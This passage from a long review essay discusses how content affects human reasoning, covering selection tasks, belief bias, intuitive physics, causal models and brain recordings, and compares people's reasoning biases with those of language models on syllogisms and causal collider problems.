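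The drinking rule and the letter rule may not pose the same problem. A drinking law still exists when someone breaks it, so people given that rule can take it for granted and look for offenders. People given the letter rule have to test whether it is true. The right cards have the same logical position in both, but looking for offenders may be easier. This objection doesn't apply to the Manchester journeys, where the students had to test a claim, but those results proved hard to repeat.

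### Conclusions that people already believe

Evans and colleagues studied belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. They used syllogisms, arguments with two premises that relate three categories. Here is a valid one:

- No cigarettes are cheap.
- Some addictive things are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes, so the conclusion follows. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises, but not in the conclusion, makes the argument invalid and leaves the conclusion as believable as before. The premises then establish that some cigarettes are not addictive, but every addictive thing could still be a cigarette. Rearranging the terms this way let the researchers combine valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

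They ran three experiments on students at Plymouth Polytechnic, mostly hiding the premises in short passages about topics such as police dogs or smoking. The students had to assume everything in the passage was true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
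|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

Belief strongly affected which arguments the students accepted. In the first experiment they were as willing to accept an invalid argument as a valid one, provided they believed the conclusion. But when the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 38 to 49 percentage points. This sensitivity to structure is hard to explain if they were judging only whether the conclusion sounded true. The instructions for the third experiment stressed that they should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically. Belief still had a large effect, so they are unlikely to have simply misunderstood the task.

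In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues checked whether some students were logical and others weren't by having each student judge two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Nine of the 16 students who accepted the first argument also accepted the second, as did eight of the 16 who had rejected the first. How a student handled one conflict between logic and belief barely predicted how that student would handle the next. The researchers concluded that the tendencies to follow logic and to follow belief compete within each person.

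Researchers disagree about how logic and belief compete. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The first is that people accept a conclusion they like without much thought and check the logic only if they don't like it. The second is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The invalid conclusions in these experiments were all compatible with the premises, so someone who confuses "could be true" with "must be true" has no reason to reject a believable one. A later paper, *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, used how long people looked at the arguments as evidence for a third explanation, that people process logic and belief in parallel and need extra time when they notice a conflict.

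If people check the logic of a conclusion only when they dislike it, they have a way to reason about an argument's structure but often don't use it. The same may be true of someone who puts the painting south of Ali and then corrects the mistake.

### Alternative causes and disabling conditions

Syllogisms about cigarettes are still some distance from everyday causal reasoning. In *Conditional Reasoning and Causation* (1991), Denise Cummins and colleagues put causes and effects into logical arguments of the form "if the cause happens, the effect happens". For example, someone might learn that if a match is struck, it lights. Four inferences are then tempting:

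- The match was struck, so it lit. (Valid)
- The match didn't light, so it wasn't struck. (Valid)
- The match lit, so it was struck. (Invalid)
- The match wasn't struck, so it didn't light. (Invalid)

A logician who takes the premise as given accepts the first two inferences, which are valid, and rejects the other two, whatever the subject. But most people know that a wet match won't light when struck. Cummins and colleagues call this a disabling condition, because it stops the effect although the cause is present. A candle can also light a match, so it is an alternative cause. The researchers chose causal statements that differed in how many disabling conditions and alternative causes people could think of. People accepted the two valid inferences more readily when there were few disabling conditions, and the two invalid ones more readily when there were few alternative causes.

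This is a content effect by the logician's definition of structure, but it isn't evidence against world models. Someone with a good causal model of matches knows that damp can stop a match from lighting and that a candle can light one without striking, so they should be less sure that a struck match lit than that a dropped stone fell. If the statements differ in their alternative causes and disabling conditions, they differ in causal structure, and a reasoner who gave the same answers to all of them would be ignoring relevant information. People seem to use such knowledge even when a problem leaves it out. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder find that people asked about two causes of one effect seem to allow for unmentioned factors, though they also make systematic errors on such problems.

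An experiment can count against a content-invariant causal model only if it changes the objects and keeps the causal structure the same. Studies of how people think about motion come closer to doing this.

### Balls, water and bullets

In the early 1980s the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked college students to predict the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube. Once the ball is out, nothing pushes it sideways, so it travels in a straight line. Many students drew a path that kept curving. McCloskey argued that people hold something like the medieval theory of impetus, in which setting an object in motion gives it an internal energy that keeps it on its original path, even if that path was curved.

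People who believe in impetus have a world model, though a false one. If students applied it consistently, they would be wrong about every object that leaves a curved tube, but their reasoning would not vary with content. Kaiser and colleagues tested whether students were this consistent. They mounted a clear plastic spiral tube, one and a half turns long, flat on a table and asked 80 University of Michigan students to draw the path of a ball bearing rolling out of the tube and the path of water from a hose flowing out of it. Most people have seen water leave a coiled garden hose. Fifty-three students drew a straight path for the water, but only 31 did so for the ball.

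Among the 53 students who solved the water problem, 58% also solved the ball problem when it came second, compared with 37% when it came first. Kaiser and colleagues treat this as a failure to transfer the solution because the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 26 or 27 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Their second experiment gives better evidence. They added a problem about a rifle with a curved barrel to those about the ball and the water, and gave all three to 81 women at the same university. No one in a pilot study had ever used such a rifle, but many insisted they had seen one in cartoons and films and that its bullets must fly straight. Of the women, 51 were right about both the water and the bullet, while 39 were right about the ball. Solving the two familiar problems first didn't help. About 45% of the women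 who did so were right about the ball, compared with 51% of those who started with it.

Some of the women explained their answers. One said that bullets always go straight and that water seems to come straight out of a hose however twisted it is, but she imagined the ball following the curve of the tube. She had taken two years of physics at school and got As. Others said that liquids and solids move differently, that the bullet was too fast to pick up the curve, or that the rifle barrel was less curved than the tube. At least one cited whirlpools as a reason for water to curve. Most of those who solved all three problems noticed what the problems had in common, and often mentioned Newton's first law or an everyday version of it.

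Kaiser and colleagues propose that people first look for an experience that supplies the answer. If they find none, they fall back on their general ideas about motion, which are often wrong. Someone who remembers a garden hose doesn't have to think about forces, so they learn nothing about the ball from solving the water problem. This fits both the difference in accuracy and the lack of transfer.

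The students' explanations also suggest that they might be reasoning consistently from a bad theory with too many variables. If someone believes that speed and substance affect whether an object keeps curving, the water and the ball don't share a structure in that person's model. Kaiser and colleagues reply that it would be a strange coincidence if the theory's errors canceled out on just the familiar problems. That is a fair reply, but people could still be remembering a fact about water and then inventing a theory to explain why the ball should be different.

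In the paper's second experiment, physics training went with better answers to both kinds of problem. Of the 43 women with training, 32 were right about both familiar objects and 24 were right about the ball, compared with 19 and 15 of the 38 without. The paper also reports that training went with better answers about the ball but not about familiar objects, which would be a good sign that people solve the two kinds of problem differently. The counts don't support that claim, so this part of the case for two stages is weak.

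Even so, the ball and the water are about the closest parallel in this older research to Chicago and the painting. The tube and the correct answer are the same, and only what moves through the tube differs.

### Knowing a rule without applying it evenly

Many students may not know the law that gives the right answer to the curved tube problem. In *The Difficulties of Executing Simple Algorithms* (2013), Gary Lupyan studied a rule that educated adults certainly know, which is that a whole number is even if its last digit is even, whatever its other digits are. People who knew this still sometimes classified numbers such as 798 as odd, and did so more often than with numbers whose digits were all even. Since they knew the rule and could apply it in one step, neither ignorance nor a long calculation can explain the mistakes. Lupyan took them as evidence that people don't carry out even simple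 procedures the way a computer does, and that their idea of an even number keeps some features of typical examples.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues found a much larger gap in Indian children's arithmetic. Children who worked in markets could calculate the total price of several goods and the change due, often in their heads, but many struggled with similar or simpler sums written the way schools write them. Schoolchildren who didn't work in markets did better on the schoolbook sums than on market transactions.

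The results in India matter more for education than the mistakes about 798, but they are harder to interpret. A child who works out a price by rounding and then adjusting is using a different method from one who writes the numbers in columns. Each group of children may have learned a good general method but be able to use it only on familiar kinds of question. That would still be a failure of transfer, but it wouldn't show that they had memorised particular sums.

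### What explains the effects of content

The oldest explanation is that familiar content reminds people of a relevant experience. Wason and Shapiro suggested that people store knowledge of everyday situations in schemata, organised sets of things that usually go together, and can find the solution there. The envelopes support this idea, since the rule helped only those who had lived with it. The rule about blue clothes is harder to explain, because 43% of students solved it and none had experience of it. An experiment by Roy D'Andrade, also described by InThinking, raises the same difficulty. It asked people to imagine managing a department store and to check that a manager had signed every receipt for more than $30. Nearly 70% chose the right receipts, although most people have never done that job. They may have reasoned by analogy with something they did know, but the explanation would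 then need to cover which analogies people find, and why those who had just solved the water problem didn't find one for the ball.

Results like these convinced many psychologists that people must rely on knowledge "more abstract than specific memories but more concrete than context-free symbolic logic", as Psychology in Action puts it. Two theories of this kind appeared in the 1980s. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general schemas for situations such as permission, in which someone has to meet a condition before doing something. This accounts for all three results, with the drinkers, the blue clothes and the receipts. Leda Cosmides proposed that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Her theory fits the drinking rule well, but it is less clear what benefit someone gets from wearing blue. Neither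 theory was meant to cover syllogisms about cigarettes or water in a hose, which don't involve permission or cheating, so neither can explain in general why content matters.

Other psychologists started from the difficulty of the logic itself. People accept "if p then q; p; so q" far more readily than "if p then q; not q; so not p", though both are valid. Oaksford and Chater (2003) set out two explanations. Supporters of mental logic hold that people have a built-in rule for the first inference but must reach the second indirectly, by supposing p and deriving a contradiction. Supporters of mental models hold that people imagine the possibilities a statement allows, and begin with only the one in which p and q are both true. On this view, they have to fill in the others before they can see that the second inference is valid.

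Without changes, both theories wrongly predict that reasoning is equally difficult whatever the subject matter. The theory of mental models is easier to extend, because knowledge can help people think of more possibilities. Someone who knows that a candle can light a match can readily imagine a match that lit without being struck, and so rejects the inference that it was struck. This is a natural explanation for the results from Cummins and colleagues. Belief bias was harder to explain. Evans and colleagues pointed out that every published model of syllogistic reasoning at the time had people work from the premises to a conclusion, whereas their students also judged the conclusion directly.

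Oaksford and Chater favour a probabilistic explanation, on which people treat "if p then q" as a claim that q is likely given p. In *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference*, Oaksford, Chater and Larkin (2000) develop this into a model of how willing people are to draw each inference. Applied to causes, two of the four come out as follows:

willingness to infer the effect from the cause = P(effect | cause)

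willingness to infer the cause from the effect = P(cause | effect)

Suppose a gardener fertilises 100 plants and leaves another 100 alone. Ninety of the fertilised plants grow quickly, and so do 60 of the others. The probability that a fertilised plant grew quickly is 0.9, while the probability that a fast-growing plant was fertilised is 90/150, or 0.6. If only ten of the unfertilised plants had grown quickly, the second probability would rise to 90/100, or 0.9, and the first would stay the same. If people reason by these probabilities, removing alternative causes should make them more willing to infer the cause from the effect, but no more willing to infer the effect from the cause, which is the pattern Cummins and colleagues found. On this explanation, people are sensibly judging how likely a conclusion is, rather than making a mistake about whether it follows logically.

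Wason and Shapiro had already suggested something similar for the selection task. Some of their students may have treated the four cards as a sample from a larger set. If so, finding a D behind the 3 would make the rule more credible, and turning over the 3 would not be foolish. The probabilistic explanation is less useful for the curved tube. It can assign different probabilities to a straight path for water and for a ball, but this only restates that people expect different things of them. It also describes people's answers but not how they reach them, so people could be estimating the probabilities from a causal model or from remembered cases.

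Nearly all of these theories have trouble explaining the mistakes about 798. Judging whether 798 is even involves no permission to enforce or cheat to catch, and the probability that a number ending in 8 is even is exactly 1. The schema theory could perhaps explain the mistakes by 798's resemblance to familiar odd numbers, since two of its digits are odd, and this is close to Lupyan's own view. The main alternative is that people know the rule and apply it, but their attention is limited and the odd digits sometimes distract them.

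## What is the evidence that people use causal models?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people respond to things that matter only to someone with a causal model. People treat preventing an event differently from finding out that it didn't happen. They predict how towers of blocks they have never seen will fall, and they judge whether one event caused another by considering what would have happened without the first. Fewer experiments test whether these models are content-invariant, because most use only one kind of object.

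### Seeing and doing

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, told 78 students at Brown University that every rocketship has two components, A and B, and that A causes B to operate. They asked roughly half whether A would still operate if B were not operating, and 68% said yes. They asked the others whether A would still operate if B were prevented from operating, and 89% said yes. Almost nobody in either group thought that B would operate without A, so the students understood which component was the cause.

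The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation explains why the wording matters. Someone who finds that B has stopped has reason to think that A has stopped too, because A normally keeps B running. But someone who stops B by hand learns nothing about A. Pearl represents the second case with an operator called "do", which sets a variable to some value and cuts its links to its usual causes:

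P(A operates | B has stopped) = 0, if A always makes B operate

P(A operates | do(stop B)) = P(A operates)

In a larger experiment, Sloman and Lagnado told some students at the University of Texas that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. They then asked whether A would have occurred if B hadn't. According to Pearl's theory it would, because imagining that B didn't occur cuts B's link to A and leaves everything else about A unchanged. Among these students, 79% said it would, compared with 36% of students who read the same relations as conditionals, such as "if A then B". The causal and conditional versions have the same logical form, so the students must have been responding to the causal relations.

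Sloman and Lagnado also put this structure into a story about a robot, in which a prism splits a beam of light in two and either half is enough to switch the robot on. The answers changed only a little, with 71% saying that the original beam would still have shone if one half had missed the robot. In a small follow-up with a more complicated structure, the gap between letters and light beams was wider, at 74% against 55%. This is some evidence that people apply one causal rule to different content, but not that they do it equally well.

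People don't always cut the links between an event and its causes. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado asked people whether Dan would have died if Bob hadn't shot. People answered differently when they were also asked what would have caused Bob not to shoot. If Bob didn't shoot because nobody gave an order, for example, perhaps nobody else would have shot either. Reasoning back to causes still requires a causal model, but Pearl's operator describes only some of the ways people imagine things going differently.

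### Simulating a tower of blocks

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict physical events by running something like the physics engine of a video game in their heads. They wrote a program to make the proposal precise. To judge whether a tower of ten blocks will fall, it goes through these steps:

1. Take the true position of every block and shift it by a random amount, with a standard deviation of a fifth of a block's shorter side. This stands for a person's uncertainty about where the blocks are.
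2. Add a small random force, about as strong as a light tap, in case of a breeze or a bump.
3. Move the blocks forward in short steps of time, applying gravity, friction and the effects of collisions at each step.
4. Record the share of the blocks that fell.
5. Repeat all this with new random shifts and forces, then average the results.

Suppose 0, 3, 10, 8 and 4 of a tower's ten blocks fall in five runs of the program. The program's answer is then 25 out of 50, or 0.5, and a person who works the same way should rate the tower as about equally likely to fall or stand.

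Thirteen people rated how likely 60 towers were to fall, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the program's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Battaglia and colleagues removed the random shifts and forces, so that the program calculated what would really happen, the correlation fell to 0.64. One tower looked precarious but was balanced. People rated it among the most likely to fall, and so did the program, because almost any small shift brings it down. The process that makes people good at predicting most towers can therefore also explain their mistake about this one.

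A flexible formula could also fit one set of ratings, so the other experiments matter more. Battaglia and colleagues kept the program's settings unchanged and used it to predict which way towers would fall. It came within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of the towers. They also made some blocks ten times as heavy as others and used colour to show which were which. People took the weights into account, and a version of the program that ignored them matched people's judgments less well (a correlation of 0.63 against 0.80). In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. The program's predictions still had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgments, even though the scenes varied in the shapes of the blocks, how they were stacked and whether the table had raised edges.

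Battaglia and colleagues also tested a rival model closer to pattern matching, which predicted people's ratings from visible features such as the number, height and position of the blocks. It did worse in every experiment, and they had to tailor the features to each one. This is good evidence against simple rules of thumb, but weaker evidence against a large network trained on many scenes, since nobody had tested one on these towers by 2013. They thought such a network would have difficulty covering so many situations with only a human lifetime of experience, and they published their data so that others could try.

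*Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) cites recent experiments in which people seemed to go straight from what they saw to a good-enough response, rather inflexibly and without simulating anything. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) raises another possibility, that people use rules general enough to cover many kinds of scene. Such rules could be as content-invariant as a simulation, so evidence against simulation isn't necessarily evidence for pattern matching.

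### Judging causes by what would have happened

Causal reasoning includes judging what caused an event one has already seen, as well as predicting events. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) showed people clips in which ball A hits ball B and B then goes through a gate, and asked them to what extent A had caused B to go through. A seems to have made the difference if B had been heading wide of the gate, and much less of a difference if B had been heading through it anyway.

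In the model that Gerstenberg and colleagues propose, a person takes ball A out of the scene and simulates where B would have gone. Nobody can know this exactly, so the model nudges B's direction at random at each moment after the collision would have happened, and repeats the simulation many times. One ingredient of the causal judgement is then:

P(the outcome would have been different | what happened, with A removed)

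Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people pairs of clips in which exactly the same thing happened, but something different would have happened without ball A. People made very different judgements about A in the two clips. Someone who matched the visible collision to familiar ones would have no reason to judge the clips differently, unless they also matched the rest of the scene. The model also fitted people's judgements better than one that used only what actually happened.

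This test isn't enough when several balls are involved. Suppose B hits A, and A then knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. Without A, B might have knocked E through itself, yet A clearly contributed. The model therefore also checks whether moving A slightly would have changed exactly when or where E went through, and gives A some credit if so. Two further tests check whether A would have been enough without B, and whether A would still have mattered if B had started from a slightly different place. The weight on each test is fitted to people's judgements, which makes it somewhat easier for the model to match them.

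The experiments are strong evidence that people consider what would have happened. But all the objects in these clips are balls, so they don't show whether people would do it equally well with a painting or a jar.

### Predicted collisions in the brain

Brain recordings offer a more direct test of whether people represent different objects in the same way. *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain* (Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher, 2019) reports brain scans of people watching videos that indicated how heavy an object was. The researchers could tell the object's mass from activity in regions involved in physical reasoning, and the same patterns indicated mass across different scenarios, materials and amounts of friction.

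In 2025 R. T. Pramod and colleagues used brain scans to argue that these regions also represent collisions before they happen. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) followed this up with electrodes in the brain of a paralysed man in a trial of brain–computer interfaces. He watched a cylinder roll towards a bowl, or a cube fly towards a mug, and either hit it or miss. The electrodes recorded "units", which are single neurons or small clusters of them.

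Bougou and colleagues used the units' activity during the rolling videos to train a decoder, a program that distinguishes hits from misses, and then tested it on the throwing videos. It was more accurate than chance from 300 milliseconds before contact, or from 400 milliseconds before when they trained it on throwing and tested it on rolling. The only units with information that transferred in this way were those that had been more active when the man judged how a tower would fall than when he judged the colours of its blocks, and more active for videos of physical events than for videos of people socialising.

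This is the best evidence so far that the brain has a code for a physical outcome that doesn't depend on the particular objects. But the finding about single units comes from one person and two scenarios. Whether an object is rolling or flying, it looks different when it is on course to hit its target than when it is on course to miss. The units might have been responding to that difference rather than to a simulation of what came next. Bougou and colleagues leave open whether the brain works out the future step by step, and note that recordings can't establish whether the activity causes people's judgements.

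### Why someone with a good model makes mistakes

Defenders of causal models accept that people make mistakes, and many explain them with what Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call resource-rational analysis. According to this approach, people have limited time, memory and computing power, so it can be sensible to use a method that needs less of them, even if it is wrong more often. Studdiford and Lupyan recognise this as the main alternative to their own explanation.

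Running fewer simulations is one way to save effort. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's ratings that each judgement about a tower used only three to seven simulations. They also found signs that people use rules of thumb instead of simulating when a simulation would take too long or need too much precision.

If people run a causal model only a few times, they will make mistakes at random. This doesn't explain why Studdiford and Lupyan's participants often made the same mistake when they saw a problem again. Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder's "mutation sampler" can produce consistent mistakes. In their account, a person imagines a typical state of a causal system, with everything present or everything absent, and then reaches other states by changing one thing at a time. Someone who stops early has mostly considered states close to the starting point, and so overestimates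 how likely those states are.

Other mistakes are harder to reconcile with simulation. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people sometimes judge two physical events together to be more likely than one of them alone. A person who estimated both probabilities from the same simulations couldn't make this mistake, because every run in which a ball hits a wall and then drops into a hole is also a run in which it drops into the hole. In 2021 Ilona Bass and colleagues replied that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. Someone might leave out the wall when asked only about the hole, but include it when asked about both. If so, people could make this mistake while still using simulation, but their answers would depend on which objects the question mentions.

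Simulation is also poorly suited to many problems described in words. A sentence about a glass falling off a table doesn't specify the table's height or the angle at which the glass lands, and a physics engine can't run without such details. Some conclusions don't require them. Anyone can tell, without imagining how the water sloshes, that it will stay in a sealed bottle while someone carries it upstairs.

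Lionel Wong and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people use their general knowledge to build a small model of each new situation. In their computer version, a language model picks out what is relevant and writes the causal model, and a program for calculating probabilities then works out what follows. This could explain the mistake about the painting, because someone who imagines a room might build a model that leaves out compass directions and then reason from it correctly.

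That explanation is plausible, but it gives pattern matching a large role, because content determines which model a person builds. Researchers could test it by showing people a map with Ali, the painting and an arrow pointing north, so they don't have to build the model themselves. If people still found the painting question harder than the Chicago one, content would have to be affecting the reasoning itself. Without tests like this, a defender can always explain a mistake by finding a shortcut that would have produced it. Massaro found the same problem with Margolis's theory of pattern matching.

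### When a content effect counts against a causal model

Suppose that Ali knocks a jar and a phone off the same table. Most people would be more confident that the jar breaks. Their answers change with the object, but this is no evidence against a causal model, because a good one would give different answers too:

P(object breaks) = P(force of the impact > force the object can withstand)

The same formula applies to both objects, but they differ in one parameter, the force each can withstand. Anyone who ignored that difference would be reasoning badly.

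Parameters can also make one problem harder than another. Suppose a person's model gives the jar a 90% chance of breaking and the phone a 55% chance, so "breaks" is the more likely outcome for both. If the person runs five simulations and gives the majority result as their answer, they will say "breaks" about 99% of the time for the jar but only about 59% for the phone. A researcher would see many more mistakes about the phone, even though the person used the same model in the same way for both.

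The problem about Ali turning around, by contrast, has no parameter for how city-like or painting-like the object is, and the answer is certain for both Chicago and the painting. The same is true of whether 798 is even. The structure alone determines the answer to such problems, so when content affects accuracy on them, it counts against the claim that people reason the same way regardless of content.

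Many everyday problems leave out a fact that the answer depends on. For example, whether soup on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove depends on how hot the soup was to begin with. If people do worse on this problem than on one about soup on the stove, they may be making different assumptions about the soup's starting temperature. Tests for causal models should therefore separate problems that depend on such assumptions from those that don't.

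It also matters whether we judge an answer by the person's own causal model or by the correct one. Some students thought that water and a ball leave a curved tube differently because one is liquid and the other solid, so the substance mattered in their model. The problem about Ali is a better test because hardly anyone believes, on reflection, that turning around moves a painting.

### Does thought have role-filler independence?

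Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum think that much of human thought has role-filler independence, though they accept that some thought has other formats. Lupyan thinks that people have only partial role-filler independence. In Studdiford and Lupyan's version of this view, the whole situation cues the response, so a relation such as "north of" is never entirely separate from the things it relates.

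Content effects on accuracy don't establish whether people have abstract concepts. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues could say that people who call 798 odd still have an abstract concept of an even number but sometimes fail to use it. That answer is reasonable only if there is separate evidence that people have the concept.

The two sides disagree about whether the representation of a relation changes with the objects. Bougou and colleagues' recordings are relevant because they concern the representation and not just the answer. At their peaks, about 16% of the units responded to whether the scene involved rolling or throwing, 8.5% responded to whether the object would hit or miss, and 3.6% responded to hits and misses differently in the two scenes. The low 3.6% figure fits Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' view. But units that didn't prefer physical events also carried information about hits and misses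 within each scene, and that information didn't transfer to the other scene, which is closer to Lupyan's partial independence.

The videos also never swapped the roles, so the cylinder always moved and the bowl always stood still. This is like testing "John loves Mary" and "Peter loves Susan" but not "Mary loves John". With full role-filler independence, a decoder trained to identify the moving object in videos of a cylinder hitting a bowl should work just as well when the bowl hits the cylinder. It should work less well than on the original videos, but still better than chance, if the independence is only partial.

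## Do comparisons of people and models agree?

Comparisons of people and models agree only partly. Studdiford and Lupyan found that content affected people and models in similar ways on everyday problems, and studies of logical reasoning have found much the same. But the broadest comparison on causal problems found that most models lack two biases that people often show, and that they follow a stated rule more strictly than people do.

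### Logic problems

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. They wrote three kinds of new problems so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

In the easiest kind of problem, people and models had to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". Both usually chose correctly, and content made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Content mattered more for syllogisms like the one about cigarettes. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not the conclusion followed. Both also did better on Wason's selection task when the rules were realistic, though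 the evidence was marginal for two of the models.

Even among syllogisms of the same type, models tended to fail on the ones that people got wrong more often. Models also favoured their top answer less strongly on syllogisms that people took longer to answer.

On the selection task, however, people and models made different mistakes. Both had to pick exactly two cards, and people tended to pick the two that the rule mentioned, such as D and 3. Models did this less often and were right more often, but they were more likely than people to pick a card like K, which can't break the rule. So realistic content can help both people and models even though they make different mistakes.

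Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may show these effects because they copied mistakes from text that people wrote, or because they learned, as people perhaps do, that believable conclusions are usually true.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) compared Google's PaLM 2 models with 139 people from an earlier experiment. The syllogisms used unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, to keep beliefs from influencing the answers. On the 27 kinds of syllogism that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The kinds that were hard for models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved some that most people got wrong.

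People and models made some of the same mistakes. When people are told that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists, most conclude that no artists are chemists. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which people chose only 3% of the time. The three syllogisms that people most consistently got wrong also stood out in the models' answers, and larger models were somewhat more prone to such fallacies than smaller ones. The order of the terms affected both people and models, even where it made no logical difference. But the models almost never answered that nothing follows, which is the right answer for another 37 kinds of syllogism. People were also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so.

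Nobody has strong beliefs about whether hunters are analysts, so belief can't explain the mistakes that people and models shared here. People and models can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to content.

The closest numerical match comes from a task about learning rules. In an older experiment, people saw sets of shapes and had to work out from labelled examples what made a shape "wudsy". There were 112 rules, ranging from "blue" to "same colour as another object". Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, described the shapes to language models in words and further trained a small model, Gemma, on people's answers. Gemma then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new sets of shapes, more than the best existing model built from logical symbols, the kind of account that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues favour.

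That comparison was fair because researchers had also fitted the symbolic model to people's answers. But it shows only that a network can learn to imitate people on this task, not that training on text is enough to make it resemble them. When Loo and colleagues trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it learned the rules better but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation. The imitation learned from people's answers carried over to 20 rules left out of the training, but hardly at all to rules about which colour was in the majority, an idea that none of the training rules used.

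### Two causes of one effect

The main contrary evidence comes from Dettki and colleagues, who in 2026 compared more than 20 models with 48 students at New York University. All their problems had the same causal structure, called a collider, in which two independent causes share one effect. For example, a table can get wet because Ali spills a drink or because the ceiling leaks.

Colliders offer two tests of causal reasoning. If the table is wet, learning that the ceiling leaks should make a spill seem less likely, because the leak already accounts for the water. This is called explaining away. If nobody has looked at the table yet, learning about the leak should not change how likely a spill seems. Changing the estimate anyway is called a Markov violation.

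Dettki and colleagues used a standard formula for the probability of the effect:

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause produces the effect when present, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces it. The formula multiplies the probabilities that each of these fails to produce the effect, which gives the probability that the table stays dry, then subtracts that from 1 to get the probability that it gets wet.

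Suppose that b is 0.2, both strengths are 0.8, and each cause is present half the time. The probability of a wet table is then:

- with neither cause, 0.2
- with one cause, 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84
- with both causes, 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.968

Now suppose that the table is wet. Because each cause is as likely to be present as absent, the probability of a spill depends only on these three numbers:

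P(spill | wet, no leak) = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.2) ≈ 0.81

P(spill | wet, leak) = 0.968 / (0.968 + 0.84) ≈ 0.54

The difference, about 0.27, measures how much the leak explains away the spill.

The students read about sociology, the weather or the economy. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students made 11 kinds of judgement on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely high urbanisation is when social mobility is high and interest in religion is low. Their explaining away was only about 0.1. They also thought one cause was more likely when the other was present, which is a Markov violation. Most models showed much stronger explaining away than the students and almost no Markov violations, but a minority did show these violations.

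To see why, Dettki and colleagues found the values of b, m₁ and m₂ that best fitted each set of answers. Most models treated the stated causes as strong and gave little weight to unmentioned ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to treating the stated causes as certain to produce the effect and as its only possible causes. The students gave less weight to the stated causes and more to unmentioned ones.

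This makes it less clear that the students' weak explaining away was a mistake. Nobody told them how strong the causes were, so the problems have no single correct answer. If someone assumes that b is 0.4 and both strengths are 0.6, the formula gives explaining away of about 0.11, close to what the students showed. Someone who assumes that the causes always produce the effect, and that nothing else can, should show 0.5. People and models could be using the same causal structure but making different assumptions about how strong the causes are and what else could produce the effect.

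The Markov violations are harder to justify, because no values of b, m₁ and m₂ make one cause evidence for the other. The earlier experiment that supplied the students' answers varied whether high or low values of each variable did the causing, and this made no significant difference. That counts against explanations that depend on knowledge of a particular subject, such as students suspecting that the two causes shared a further cause like wealth.

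These findings also show that correlation, a common measure of agreement, can be high even when models and people differ clearly in the biases that psychologists use to tell how people reason. After reasoning step by step, some models made 11 judgements that had a correlation of about 0.85 with the students'. For example, both rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present.

### An earlier test with four models

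In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared the same 48 students with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. How closely the models' judgements correlated with the students' ranged from 0.39 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for Gemini. GPT-3.5 showed larger Markov violations than the students, while the other three models put the chance of one cause at about 50% whether or not the other cause was present.

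The models did worse at explaining away. Compared with not knowing whether the ceiling leaks, learning that it does should make a spill seem less likely, and learning that it doesn't should make a spill seem more likely. No model clearly showed both effects. Gemini's estimate fell when the other cause was present but barely rose when it was absent. Claude's estimate rose in both cases, though it should have fallen when the other cause was present.

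Part of the difference from the 2026 results may come from the measure. The 2026 study subtracted the estimate made with the other cause present from the estimate made with it absent, and left out the estimate made without knowing whether that cause was present. A model can score well even if its estimate changes only when it learns that the other cause is present, or only when it learns that the cause is absent. The 2026 study also tested newer models, so the improvement may be real as well.

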